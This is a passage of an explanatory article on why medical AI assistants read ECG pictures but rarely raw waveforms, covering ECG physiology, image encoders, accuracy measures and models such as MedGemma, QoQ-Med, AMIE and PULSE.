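# Medical AI assistants that read images but not ECGs and other physiological signals, and what this means for patient safety

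## The ECG, other body signals, and how a language model takes them in

A medical AI assistant is a program that answers questions about symptoms, test results and treatment. It is built on a large language model, a network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many assistants also accept pictures, so a doctor or patient can give them a chest X-ray or a photograph of a rash. An electrocardiogram (ECG), the standard recording of the heart's electrical activity, is measured as a list of voltages over time. Few assistants accept that list, though most will comment on a photograph of an ECG. Few accept the measured values of brain recordings, pulse waveforms and most other signals that doctors follow over time.

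### What an ECG records

Each heartbeat begins as an electrical impulse in a cluster of cells near the top of the heart. The impulse spreads through the two upper chambers (the atria), passes through a relay point, and then spreads through the two lower chambers (the ventricles), which pump the blood out. This activity produces small voltages at the skin. For a 12-lead ECG, a nurse or technician sticks ten electrodes on the limbs and chest, and the machine combines their readings into twelve voltage differences, usually recorded over ten seconds. Each voltage difference is called a lead and corresponds to a different angle on the heart. Leads II, III and aVF cover the underside, for example, while V1 to V6 run across the chest. An impulse moving towards a lead's positive electrode moves the recorded line up, and one moving away moves it down. A single event therefore looks different from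 lead to lead, and damage to one wall of the heart may show in only a few of them.

A normal beat has three visible parts. The P wave is a low bump produced as the atria activate. The QRS complex is a tall, narrow spike produced as the much more muscular ventricles activate. The T wave is a broader bump produced as the ventricles recover. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, is normally flat.

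Doctors also measure how long parts of the trace last. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and normally lasts 120 to 200 milliseconds (ms). The QRS complex normally lasts about 80 to 100 ms, and a duration above 120 ms suggests a fault in the pathways that carry the impulse through the ventricles. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. It changes with heart rate, so doctors correct it, commonly by dividing it by the square root of the time between beats. A long corrected QT interval, which some drugs cause, raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm and sudden death.

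Some diagnoses depend only on a measurement. If the PR interval exceeds 200 ms, the patient has first-degree block, which means every impulse still reaches the ventricles, but late. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI models can justify an ECG diagnosis step by step, applies this rule using software that works on the raw signal. The software marks the PR interval as prolonged when it exceeds 200 ms in most of the beats it detects. These beats can have a normal shape, and it is hard to tell an interval of 190 ms from one of 210 ms by eye, although only the second counts as block.

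Other diagnoses depend on recognising a pattern. In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of contracting together, so the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes arrive at irregular intervals. An ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI) is a heart attack that doctors recognise by a raised ST segment. An occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) is a heart attack caused by an acutely blocked coronary artery, whether or not the ECG meets the STEMI criteria.

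Minutes matter in the last two because heart muscle starts to die once its blood supply stops. *The Irreversible March of Time*, a review of treatment delays, describes the injury as a wave-front that moves outward from the inner layer of the heart wall. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association set the targets for US hospitals in their *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS*: an ECG done and interpreted within 10 minutes of first medical contact and, for STEMI, a device in the blocked artery within 90. Among patients who get this treatment, each 30 minutes of delay is associated with a 7.5% increase in the relative risk of dying within a year.

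The STEMI criteria are also measurements. In most leads, the ACC/AHA require new ST elevation of at least 1 mm on the standard printout (0.1 mV) in two neighbouring leads. In V2 and V3, the threshold is 2 mm for men of 40 and over, 2.5 mm for younger men and 1.5 mm for women. These thresholds miss many blocked arteries. According to *Angiographic prevalence of occlusion myocardial infarction*, about 25% of heart attack patients without qualifying ST elevation have a completely blocked artery, or 34% if near-total blockages are included. These patients do not go for emergency treatment, and they die at twice the rate of other heart attack patients without qualifying ST elevation.

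OMI may be the better category, but Mashiah, Elbassel and Zornitzki (2026), in *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, point out that existing studies do not establish that acting on signs of OMI improves outcomes, and that it has no internationally accepted definition. Any accuracy figure for OMI therefore depends partly on which definition the researchers chose. The timing of the ECG also matters, because a blockage can come and go. In one large registry that ACC/AHA cite, 11% of patients with an eventual diagnosis of STEMI had a first ECG that did not show it.

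### One recording, two forms

An ECG machine measures voltages, and the most direct record of them, called the waveform, is a table of numbers. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes a public collection of 21,837 such recordings from 18,885 patients. The original devices took 400 samples a second, and the team resampled the signals to 500. Each recording covers 12 leads for 10 seconds, so it holds 12 × 500 × 10 = 60,000 numbers, in steps of a millionth of a volt.

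The other form is a page, usually printed at a standard scale of 25 mm per second and 10 mm per millivolt, so 1 mm across is 40 ms and 1 mm up is 0.1 mV. The 200 ms limit for the PR interval is 5 mm on paper, or 100 consecutive samples in the file. An ECG picture is a photograph, scan or screenshot of that page.

An ECG picture usually shows only part of the signal that the machine recorded. The most common layout has three rows of four 2.5-second segments, with one lead running for the full ten seconds along the bottom. Eleven leads at 2.5 seconds and one at ten make 37.5 seconds of signal, or 31% of the 120 seconds recorded. Reyna, Weigle and colleagues (2026), whose *ECG-image-database* pairs ECG pictures with their original signals, note that even a perfect conversion from picture back to numbers cannot recover the missing segments, although software can estimate some of them from the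 overlap between leads. How much this matters depends on what the reader is looking for. A long PR interval is present in nearly every beat, so it can be seen in 2.5 seconds, which usually contain two to four beats. But a single abnormal beat in the eighth second will appear only in the leads shown for that moment.

Measuring intervals on an ECG image also requires knowing the paper speed. Akershus University Hospital in Norway, which supplied some of the printouts in that collection, prints at 50 mm per second. A normal PR interval of 160 ms covers 8 mm on its paper, and anyone who assumes the usual 25 mm per second will measure 320 ms and diagnose heart block. A waveform file stores the sampling rate with the signal, so the reader doesn't have to assume a time scale.

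Hospitals often can't share raw ECG data. Reyna and colleagues explain that many ECG systems are proprietary, which makes the data difficult or costly to share, and that a PDF or printout is frequently the only way to get a recording out.

### The other signals

The ECG belongs to a family of physiological time series, meaning body signals that a device measures repeatedly over time. Han, Beyan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in medical time series analysis*, observe that such data are more continuous than medical images or text and usually come in several channels at once, with the clinical meaning spread over the shape of the wave, its timing and the relations between channels. The main ones, with one decision for each, are these:

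| Signal | What it records | A decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltages at the scalp from brain activity | Whether an unresponsive patient is having a seizure and needs drugs to stop it |
| Pulse waveform (PPG) | Changes in light at a fingertip or wrist as blood pulses through | Whether an irregular pulse calls for an ECG to look for atrial fibrillation |
| Fetal heart rate | The baby's heart rate during labour, usually alongside the contractions | Whether to speed up the birth, if necessary by caesarean |
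| Spirometry | The volume and speed of air as a patient blows out | Whether narrowed airways explain the breathlessness, and so whether an inhaler may help |
| Intensive-care monitoring | Blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen level and breathing, around the clock | When to start or increase a drug that supports blood pressure |

### How a picture gets into a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model has a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called an embedding. This is a long list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. Any other kind of input must also enter the model as vectors like these.

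Language models are built to read text, so developers add two parts in front of the model to handle pictures. An encoder turns the picture into vectors that summarise its content. A projector, a much smaller network, converts those vectors into ones the language model can take as tokens.

The encoder starts by cutting the picture into squares. In one common set-up, which *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) uses to compare encoders, the picture is 336 pixels wide and 336 high, and each square patch is 14 pixels on a side. That gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. With three colour values per pixel, a patch is 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) sets out, the encoder strings these numbers into one column x and computes

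v = Wx + b

where W is a matrix of learned weights with 588 columns, b is a learned offset, and v is the vector for that patch. The encoder then adds information about where the patch sat in the picture. Its later layers mix information between patches, so that the vector for a bit of line comes to reflect how the line continues next door.

The projector then converts each patch vector separately. The language model receives the results in one sequence with the user's question, "exactly as if they were token embeddings" (*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, 2026). In that paper's basic set-up, the researchers train only the projector and leave the encoder and the language model unchanged, so a fairly small part can connect two large networks that were trained separately. The projector still needs examples to learn from. The recipe in *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* first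 trains it alone on 558,000 image-text pairs, then trains it together with the language model on 665,000 examples of instructions about images.

A model with only an image encoder can't make sense of the 60,000 voltages in the ECG file. The encoder's first step takes 588 pixel values at a time, and the file has no pixels. A programmer could split the voltages into groups of 588 and feed them in anyway, but the weights in W come from training on pictures, so the resulting vectors would be meaningless to the rest of the system.

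Giving the model the signal as text does not work much better. Han and colleagues state that standard text tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, cannot directly handle continuous signals. Some researchers therefore convert the signal into symbols or strings of numbers and put those in the prompt. Even at only two tokens per number, ten seconds of a full ECG would take up 120,000 tokens.

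That leaves two realistic options. Developers can build a waveform encoder with its own projector, or users can plot the signal and send the image. Oh and colleagues had to do both when they compared models on the same recordings. They gave the one model designed for time series the twelve leads as arrays of numbers at 100 samples a second. For all the others, they plotted the signals as standard 12-lead images.

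Drawing an ECG as a low-resolution image loses detail. At 25 mm per second, a ten-second trace is 250 mm long. If the image is 336 pixels wide, each millimetre gets about 1.3 pixels, which is the entire difference between a PR interval of 200 ms and one of 240 ms. A model that accepts larger images loses less detail.

### How to measure whether a reading is right

Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test correctly identifies as sick. Specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and plain accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct.

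This example uses the STEMI criteria to look for OMI. Mashiah and colleagues report a pooled analysis of three studies with 23,704 patients, in which ST elevation had a sensitivity of 43.6% and a specificity of 96.5% for OMI. Looking for the wider set of OMI signs raised sensitivity to 78.1% and lowered specificity to 94.4%. They also report that 1.9% of 24,511 consecutive emergency patients with chest pain had OMI. The table applies these rates to 10,000 such patients, of whom 190 have OMI and 9,810 do not. The three studies differed a good deal, so the counts are illustrative and should not be read as a forecast for any hospital.

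| Method | OMI caught, of 190 | False alarms, of 9,810 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEMI criteria | 83 | 343 | 43.6% | 96.5% | 95.5% | 70% |
| Wider OMI signs | 148 | 549 | 78.1% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 86% |
| Answering "no OMI" every time | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 98.1% | 50% |

Plain accuracy ranks these methods in exactly the wrong order. The method that misses every blocked artery scores best, because almost everyone with chest pain has something else. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the 190 patients with a blocked artery the same total weight as the 9,810 without one.

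How far to trust an alarm also depends on the proportion of patients who have OMI. With the STEMI criteria in this example, 83 of 426 alarms are correct, or about one in five. If half the patients had OMI, more than nine in ten alarms would be correct, with the same sensitivity and specificity. This matters for AI research because disease is often far more common in test sets than in a waiting room. Oh and colleagues, for example, aimed for 100 positive and 100 negative samples per diagnosis in their benchmark. This balance is sensible for comparing models, and it means that coin-flipping scores 50%, but the results are little help in estimating how many false alarms an emergency department would see.

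Many programs give a score instead of a yes or no, and someone then picks the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more sick people but also causes more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, where the curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. If three sick patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the sick patient scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A hospital still has to choose one threshold, and two programs with the same AUC can miss very different numbers of heart attacks at the thresholds their makers chose.

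## Which signals current medical assistants accept

A model may comment on an ECG photograph even if its developer never trained or tested it on ECGs. An input is supported if the developer trained and tested the model on it and says the model is for it. An input is accepted but unsupported if the model can take it in and will answer questions about it, but those conditions are not met. An input is impossible to submit if the system has no part that can turn it into tokens. For most current medical models, an ECG picture is accepted but unsupported, and an ECG waveform is impossible to submit.

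Inputs that an assistant accepts but doesn't support are probably the most dangerous for patients. Software that can't open a waveform file shows an error message, so the user knows it hasn't read the ECG. But when the user uploads a photograph of the same ECG, the assistant answers fluently, in the same tone it uses for a chest X-ray.

### MedGemma and its image encoder

MedGemma is Google's family of open medical models, which developers can download and adapt. The first versions came out in May and July 2025. The *MedGemma 1 model card* lists only text and images as inputs, and one of the three versions takes text alone. The software resizes each image to 896 by 896 pixels, and the encoder turns it into 256 tokens.

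According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google trained *MedGemma* on 231,483 chest X-rays, about 108,000 single slices from CT and MRI scans, 199,258 photographs of the retina, about 53,000 skin images and 32.6 million small patches of pathology slides. None of these collections consists of ECGs. A few ECG pictures may be among the 41,853 images from biomedical articles or the general web images that Google also used in training. But Google's image tests concentrate on radiology, skin, pathology and eyes, so an ECG picture is an unsupported input.

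The 256 tokens also limit how finely the model can represent a trace. If a ten-second ECG fills the width of the image, each token covers on average a square 56 pixels wide, or a little over 0.6 seconds of the recording, which is about three times the 200 ms limit for the PR interval. One token can still carry information about several small features, but the encoder must have learned which features matter.

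Google released MedGemma 1.5 in January 2026. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) lists the additions: whole CT and MRI scans, whole pathology slides, successive chest X-rays, the location of anatomical features on an X-ray, and lab reports. The encoder still takes only flat colour images. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the software therefore feeds in a CT scan as a sequence of up to 85 slices, or 21,760 tokens.

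A CT scan is a three-dimensional grid of numbers that measure how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays. Google's team converts each number into a colour. The red channel covers the full range from air to dense bone, the green channel covers soft tissue, and the blue channel covers a narrow range that brings out bleeding in the brain. The team trained MedGemma on 282,963 CT examples prepared this way. Plotting an ECG is much simpler, and Google could have trained MedGemma on plotted ECGs in the same way, but the new training sets for version 1.5 contain none.

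In the announcement, Golden and Mahvar describe a new ability as "Chest X-ray time series review". "Time series" here means two chest X-rays of the same patient, an earlier one and a current one, not a waveform such as an ECG. In the test, the model has to answer whether a condition such as pneumonia has improved, stayed stable or worsened. Version 1.5 scored an average of 65.7% across the classes, compared with 61.1% for version 1.

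As of July 2026, Google's *MedGemma* page listed only versions 1 and 1.5. Google warns on the same page that the model "isn't yet clinical-grade", and Golden and Mahvar add that its outputs are not meant to inform diagnosis or treatment directly. Support for an input therefore gives developers only a starting point, and does not mean that a regulator has cleared a finished product that uses it.

Google also offers MedGemma's image encoder separately as MedSigLIP. It takes an image and a set of candidate captions, converts them into vectors, and scores how well each caption fits the image. It doesn't generate text. Google trained it on chest X-rays, skin and eye images, pathology slides, and CT and MRI slices.

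MedSigLIP shows what can happen when a model receives an unsupported input. Google's sample code scores an image against four captions about arms and legs, with and without a rash, and converts the scores into percentages that always add up to 100%. If a user runs this code on an ECG picture, it will still divide 100% among the four captions. If the user changes the captions to "normal ECG" and "heart attack", it will divide 100% between those. The percentages only rank the captions against each other, and they don't measure whether MedSigLIP has learned to read ECGs.

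### Hulu-Med

Hulu-Med, an open model family from a team based mainly at Zhejiang University in China, covers more kinds of images than MedGemma, including video. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 16.7 million samples of text and images covering 14 types of medical imaging, including X-rays, CT, MRI, pathology, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin images and photographs of the retina. The model cuts all of these into the same kind of square patch, so one encoder can handle a single image, a scan or an hour of surgical video.

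Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Hulu-Med's input is "restricted to medical text and visual data". They call adding genomic and molecular data the next frontier, and don't include ECGs in that plan. Hulu-Med can take a picture of an ECG, since it accepts images of any resolution, but it is unclear whether its training included a meaningful number of ECG printouts.

The developers have kept updating the Hulu-Med family. Their news on FriendliAI's *Hulu-Med-Flash-Preview-27B* page dates the latest release to April 2026. They advertise shorter reasoning, faster output and a higher score on a test of health conversations, but mention no new kind of input.

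### Models that do take ECGs

Google connected an ECG encoder to a language model a year before MedGemma. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Med-Gemini, a family of research models with different inputs. One of them, Med-Gemini-S 1.0, takes the raw waveform of a 12-lead ECG. Google built it from Gemini 1.0 Nano, its smallest model at the time, by adding a specialised encoder through cross-attention. Extra layers inside the language model access the encoder's vectors while it generates the answer, so the vectors are not part of the token sequence that contains the user's question.

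The researchers tested the model on fixed-answer questions from ECG-QA, a collection of questions about ECGs. With the language model's weights unchanged, it got 57.7% right, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4. Training those weights too raised accuracy only to 58.4%. This suggests developers can add ECGs without retraining the whole language model, but an assistant that gets about two in five questions wrong is far from useful in a clinic. Saab and colleagues call this a proof of concept.

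Google built the family's ECG model separately from Med-Gemini-M 1.5, which it based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and tuned on X-rays, pathology and skin images. Nobody could therefore apply the ECG model's waveform encoder and the image model's medical training to the same patient's data at once. The stated inputs of the open MedGemma release are text and images, so it did not keep the ECG encoder and users cannot submit a waveform.

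AMIE, Google's other research system with an ECG input, takes ECGs as pictures and never receives the voltages. It conducts diagnostic conversations by chat. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that also accepts skin photographs, ECG tracings and clinical documents. This version runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, with added instructions on what to look for, such as the heart rate, the rhythm and the main intervals. It can ask a patient with heart symptoms for a tracing. The researchers compared it with primary care doctors in 105 scenarios played by patient actors, some of which involved an ECG.

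QoQ-Med, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts both medical images and ECG waveforms. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images, and attached an existing ECG encoder through a new projector. The ECG enters the model as tokens alongside the image and text, and either the image or the ECG can be missing. The 2.61 million training samples cover ECGs and eight kinds of image, including mammograms and CT scans. They mention brain recordings (EEG) as another signal that doctors use, but the ECG is the only waveform in the training data.

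Dai and colleagues also compared the inputs of five earlier open medical models. Two of them, Med-Flamingo and BiomedGPT, had been trained on some ECG images, but none had been trained on the raw signal.

QoQ-Med can take ECGs as input, but its developers warn that it accepts only images and text when loaded with transformers, the standard software library for such models. They add the ECG input through workarounds that are hard to move into that library. A hospital that chose QoQ-Med for its ECG input could therefore install it in the usual way and be unable to use it with ECGs.

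MedTVT-R1, another research model from 2025, combines ECG waveforms with chest X-rays and blood test results. It accepts far fewer types of images than QoQ-Med.

The table sets out these systems' inputs. "Accepted" means accepted but unsupported, and "No" means impossible to submit as a signal.

| System | X-ray | CT/MRI | Pathology | Skin and eye images | ECG picture | ECG waveform | Other time series |
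|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1 | Supported | Single slices | Patches | Supported | Accepted | No | No |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Supported | Whole scans, as slices | Whole slides, as patches | Supported | Accepted | No | No |
| MedSigLIP | Supported | Slices in training, no published test | Supported | Supported | Accepted | No | No |
| Hulu-Med | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | Accepted, training unclear | No | No |
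| Med-Gemini-M 1.5 | Supported | Single images | Supported | Skin supported, eye accepted | Accepted | No | No |
| Med-Gemini-S 1.0 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Supported | No |
| AMIE | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Skin photographs tested | Tested | No | No |
| QoQ-Med | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | Accepted | Supported, with special set-up | No |
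| MedTVT-R1 | Chest only | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Supported | No |

None of these models has an encoder for EEG, pulse waveforms, fetal heart rate or spirometry (last column). A user can still plot any of these signals and submit the image, and the model will probably answer.

### General chatbots and consumer health services

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept photographs, including pictures of ECGs. Some can also open a file of voltages by writing and running code. The code might measure the intervals or plot the signal, and the language model then uses the code's output. This gets around a missing encoder, but the accuracy of the answer depends on the code.

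Consumer health services such as OpenAI's Health in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Health let people link their medical records and wearable devices, and Anthropic, Google and Amazon have comparable features. However, a model linked to a watch may not receive the waveform. An Apple Watch ECG is a 30-second recording from a single lead. The phone stores the voltages, about 512 a second, together with the average heart rate and a classification from Apple's software, such as normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation. Another app can request the classification and the heart rate without reading the voltages.

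It is unclear whether any of these services passes raw waveforms to its language model, but summaries seem much more likely. A heart rate and a classification take up only a few tokens. Without a waveform encoder, the watch's 15,360 voltages would take up more than 30,000, at two tokens per number. In the Med-Gemini paper, Saab and colleagues also gave summaries, namely heart rate over long periods and activity levels, as examples of wearable data that medical models might use in future.

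A year of heart-rate readings can show that a person's resting pulse has risen by ten beats a minute, but it can't show a raised ST segment, which can be a sign of a blocked artery. A service could therefore hold thousands of heart-rate readings from a user with chest pain and still have no evidence about whether an artery is blocked.

### Why pictures came first

The best-supported explanation is that medical developers inherited their image encoders. Google further trained the encoder from Gemma 3, its general open model, on medical pictures. Medical data made up only 2% of the training mix by weight, and the rest was the encoder's original general data. Jiang and colleagues also started from a ready-made encoder of the same type. A developer who starts this way can input any kind of picture before collecting any X-rays. For the ECG, Dai and colleagues had to find a separate encoder, add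 a projector and train the connection from scratch. None of these teams states that it left out waveforms to avoid this work, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits what they built.

Training data offer a partial explanation. Dai and colleagues observe that earlier medical models learned mostly from chest X-rays, retinal photographs and pathology slides. Even a developer who adds ECGs can find that the common image types dominate training, because they supply most of the examples. QoQ-Med's training method counters this by dividing the learning signal from each kind of data by

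√N × μ

where N is the number of questions of that kind in the current batch and μ is the model's average reward on them. Suppose a batch has 64 X-ray questions and 4 ECG questions, with the same average reward. The X-ray signal is divided by 8μ and the ECG signal by 2μ, so each ECG question counts four times as much as each X-ray question. A similar adjustment then favours rare and difficult questions within each kind.

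Scarce data can't be the whole explanation. PTB-XL's 21,837 public ECGs are few compared with 231,483 chest X-rays, but MedGemma's training data included sets of just 1,469 knee X-rays and 2,047 skin images. Google had also used labelled ECGs for Med-Gemini the year before. It had enough data to train MedGemma on at least some ECGs, as images if not as waveforms.

The evidence that file formats are a cause is weaker. The proprietary ECG systems that Reyna and colleagues describe give developers a reason to prefer images, which have a widely used common format, DICOM, that Google now supports for MedGemma applications on its cloud service. But DICOM can also store ECG waveforms, and none of the developers discussed here says they left waveforms out because of formats. QoQ-Med's trouble with the transformers library is stronger evidence of a practical obstacle, but this one arises after the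 file is opened, because the standard software had no ready place to put the signal.

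## The case for reading the ECG as a picture

Many clinics keep ECGs only on paper, and a patient who wants a second opinion often has only a photograph. The same problem arises with old scanned records and with patients referred from another hospital. Most automated ECG readers can't help in these cases because they need the raw signal. *Teaching multimodal LLMs to comprehend 12-lead electrocardiographic images* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that this signal "may be unavailable in resource-limited settings". ECG-GPT is a program that writes diagnostic statements from ECG images. Its paper, *Artificial intelligence-based automated interpretation of images of electrocardiograms* (2026), adds that poorer regions also lack people to read the printouts, and calls this reliance on experts "a major bottleneck".

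Supporters also point out that doctors themselves read ECGs as pictures. Liu and colleagues call images "the primary format used by clinicians", and *Assessing the performance of zero-shot visual question answering* notes that ECGs begin as waveforms but doctors commonly assess them in two dimensions. If a cardiologist can make a diagnosis from the page, the page must contain enough information for it.

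The last argument is that developers can reuse an existing image encoder and only have to train a vision-language model further on ECG pictures. The resulting model can answer questions and write reports, whereas older ECG classifiers choose from a fixed list of conditions.

### How PULSE learned to read ECG pictures

PULSE is a vision-language model for ECG pictures, and its developers have published the model, data and code. Liu, Bai and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images*, and the 2026 paper reports a revised version. Public ECG collections consist almost entirely of waveforms, so the team had to create the pictures and the questions about them.

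The team plotted the waveforms with a program called ECG-Image-Kit, usually as black traces on a red grid in the standard layout. They then distorted about half the pictures to imitate real paper, with creases, wrinkles, rotation, yellowing, noise and lower resolution. They also varied the arrangement of the leads and removed the grid from 2% of the pictures. They printed a header on some pictures, showing the patient's age and sex, the heart rate and the heart's electrical axis (the overall direction of the impulse through the ventricles).

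The header makes the pictures more realistic, but it also lets a model use the printed numbers instead of analysing the trace. Liu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o, the general model they used for comparison, diagnosed an abnormal axis this way. PULSE could have learned to do the same from its own training pictures.

The questions and answers form a dataset called ECGInstruct, which has 1,156,110 samples according to the preprint. Of these, 69% come from a hospital in Boston and the rest from German and Brazilian collections. The samples cover basic features (such as intervals), heart rhythm, the shape of the waves, and full reports. Report writing makes up 44% of the samples.

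Llama 3, a language model, wrote the questions and answers for most of PULSE's training data from existing ECG reports. A second language model scored them, and human experts reviewed the low-scoring ones. Llama 3 processes only text, so it had no access to the traces it described. One sample answer describes the heart rate as "not explicitly stated" and then as normal "based on the ECG tracing". PULSE was therefore trained partly on descriptions that nobody had derived from the picture.

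The model itself uses standard parts. The image encoder is CLIP, which had already learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. A small projector connects it to Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Training minimises

L = −Σ log p(Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁, Q, I)

where I is the picture, Q is the question and Aᵢ is the i-th token of the target answer. The loss is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability, given the picture, the question and the answer so far. Training took 40 hours on eight H100 chips, which is cheap by the standards of the field.

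In the preprint, the team trained only the projector and the language model, leaving the encoder's weights unchanged. For the 2026 version, they trained the encoder too. Accuracy on questions about real ECG images rose from 58.0% to 64.0%, although accuracy on ECG-QA fell slightly. Most of the improvement over general models apparently didn't require further training of the encoder, which was built for web photographs. The training method also worked with Qwen2-VL as the starting model, which reached 60.4% on the same questions.

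### PULSE's results

The team built a benchmark, ECGBench, from nine sets of test questions. Four use separate test samples from collections that also supplied PULSE's training data, and five come from sources not used in its training. The table gives the scores in the 2026 paper, with AUC multiplied by 100. GPT-4o graded the reports and the conversations out of 100, and its grades correlated closely with those of cardiologists.

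| Test | Source used in training? | Measure | Guessing | GPT-4o | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, broad diagnoses | Yes | AUC | 50.3 | 55.6 | 82.9 |
| PTB-XL, reports | Yes | Grade | 0 | 50.2 | 65.4 |
| CODE-15%, six conditions | Yes | AUC | 48.8 | 59.9 | 91.7 |
| ECG-QA | Yes | Accuracy | 16.2 | 35.2 | 71.6 |
| CPSC 2018 | No | AUC | 51.2 | 50.9 | 80.7 |
| CSN, eight options | No | Accuracy | 11.6 | 57.5 | 87.9 |
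| G12EC, eight options | No | Accuracy | 12.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 |
| MMMU ECG, four options | No | Accuracy | 24.2 | 43.5 | 64.0 |
| ECG Arena, conversations | No | Grade | 0 | 33.5 | 41.5 |

Liu and colleagues report that PULSE was 21 to 33 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o on data from unfamiliar sources. This large gain shows that training on ECG pictures works. But the commercial models tested were all from 2024, so the results provide little evidence of PULSE's lead over current ones.

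PULSE also scores close to programs that receive the waveform. The best of these scored 83.3 on the broad PTB-XL diagnoses and 82.8 on CPSC 2018, about two points or less above PULSE. According to the preprint, some of these programs were set up differently, so the comparison is rough.

The gains are less impressive on realistic material. Only MMMU ECG and ECG Arena use real ECG images. Together they make up 250 of the 11,247 test items, and their images come from textbooks, case reports and teaching websites. In ECG Arena, PULSE beat the best general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by only about four points. Three cardiology experts answered 30 of the MMMU ECG questions and averaged 84.4%, about 20 points above PULSE's score on the full set.

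Liu and colleagues also printed 150 test pictures and photographed them. Accuracy fell from 96% to 92% on CSN and from 81.4% to 80.0% on G12EC. On CPSC 2018, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 59.0 to 47.8. They describe the loss as modest, which is fair for CSN and G12EC, but the 11-point fall on CPSC 2018 matters if photographs are the main reason to use the model.

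Another experiment replaced the image encoder with a waveform encoder and trained both versions on the same data. The image version did better throughout, especially on data from unfamiliar sources. This is weak evidence that pictures are the better input, because the waveform encoder started from random weights while the image encoder, CLIP, was already trained. The result does support the engineering argument, since a developer who chooses pictures can start with a trained encoder.

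### ECG pictures in simulated consultations

PULSE's tests mostly supply a picture and a question, but a patient who sends a photograph to an assistant also describes symptoms. Google's AMIE study tested this situation. Saab and colleagues chose ECGs with ambiguous labels from PTB-XL and wrote a matching medical history for each. Patient actors sent the pictures during text chats with AMIE or with one of 19 primary care doctors. Half the ECG pictures were phone photographs of a computer screen.

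Across all 105 scenarios, AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. For the ECG scenarios alone, the difference was not statistically significant. Cardiologists rated AMIE's interpretation of the ECGs more highly than the doctors', but the doctors were working by text chat, without their usual tools. Google's announcement, *AMIE gains vision* (Saab and Freyberg, 2025), acknowledges that this setting under-represents clinicians' expertise.

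The automated tests are less encouraging. In chats with a simulated patient, AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 28% of the ECG cases, compared with 84% for one collection of skin photographs and 98% for clinical documents. Part of the gap arose because AMIE had to name a specific ECG diagnosis without a list of options. But Gemini had invented the patients' symptoms to fit the correct diagnosis, which should have made the cases easier.

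Saab and colleagues themselves say that reading ECGs from images, without the detail of the raw signal, is "inherently more challenging". When they trained Gemini further on medical data, its ECG analysis showed signs of improvement, but its management plans got worse. Even if tuning an existing model needs no new parts, it may damage abilities that a general assistant needs.

### What shrinking the page costs

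The main technical objection is that the model receives a much smaller picture than the doctor does. MedGemma works at 896 by 896 pixels. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google found that many medical image tasks worked reasonably well even at 448 by 448, and it released MedSigLIP at that size. However, those tasks did not focus on ECGs.

In an image 896 pixels wide, each millimetre of a 250 mm trace gets 896 / 250 = 3.6 pixels, so one pixel covers about 11 ms. The table repeats the calculation for other image sizes. It assumes that the trace fills the width of the image and that the encoder uses the common patch size of 14 pixels.

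| What the encoder receives | Pixels per mm | Time per pixel | Voltage per pixel | Time per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page at 336 pixels | 1.3 | 30 ms | 0.074 mV | 417 ms |
| Whole page at 448 pixels | 1.8 | 22 ms | 0.056 mV | 313 ms |
| Whole page at 896 pixels | 3.6 | 11 ms | 0.028 mV | 156 ms |
| One 2.5-second lead at 896 pixels | 14.3 | 2.8 ms | 0.007 mV | 39 ms |

Even at 896 pixels, a patch covers more time than a normal QRS complex, which lasts 80 to 100 ms. A narrow spike inside the patch still changes the patch's vector, so this is less damaging than it sounds.

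Image resolution is a harder limit. The difference between a PR interval of 190 ms and one of 210 ms is less than two pixels in an image 896 pixels wide, and less than one in an image 336 pixels wide. The 1 mm threshold for ST elevation is 3.6 pixels at the larger size and only 1.3 at the smaller. Resizing leaves some finer information in the shades of grey along the edge of a line, and an encoder could in principle learn to use it, but a crease or a slight blur could easily erase it.

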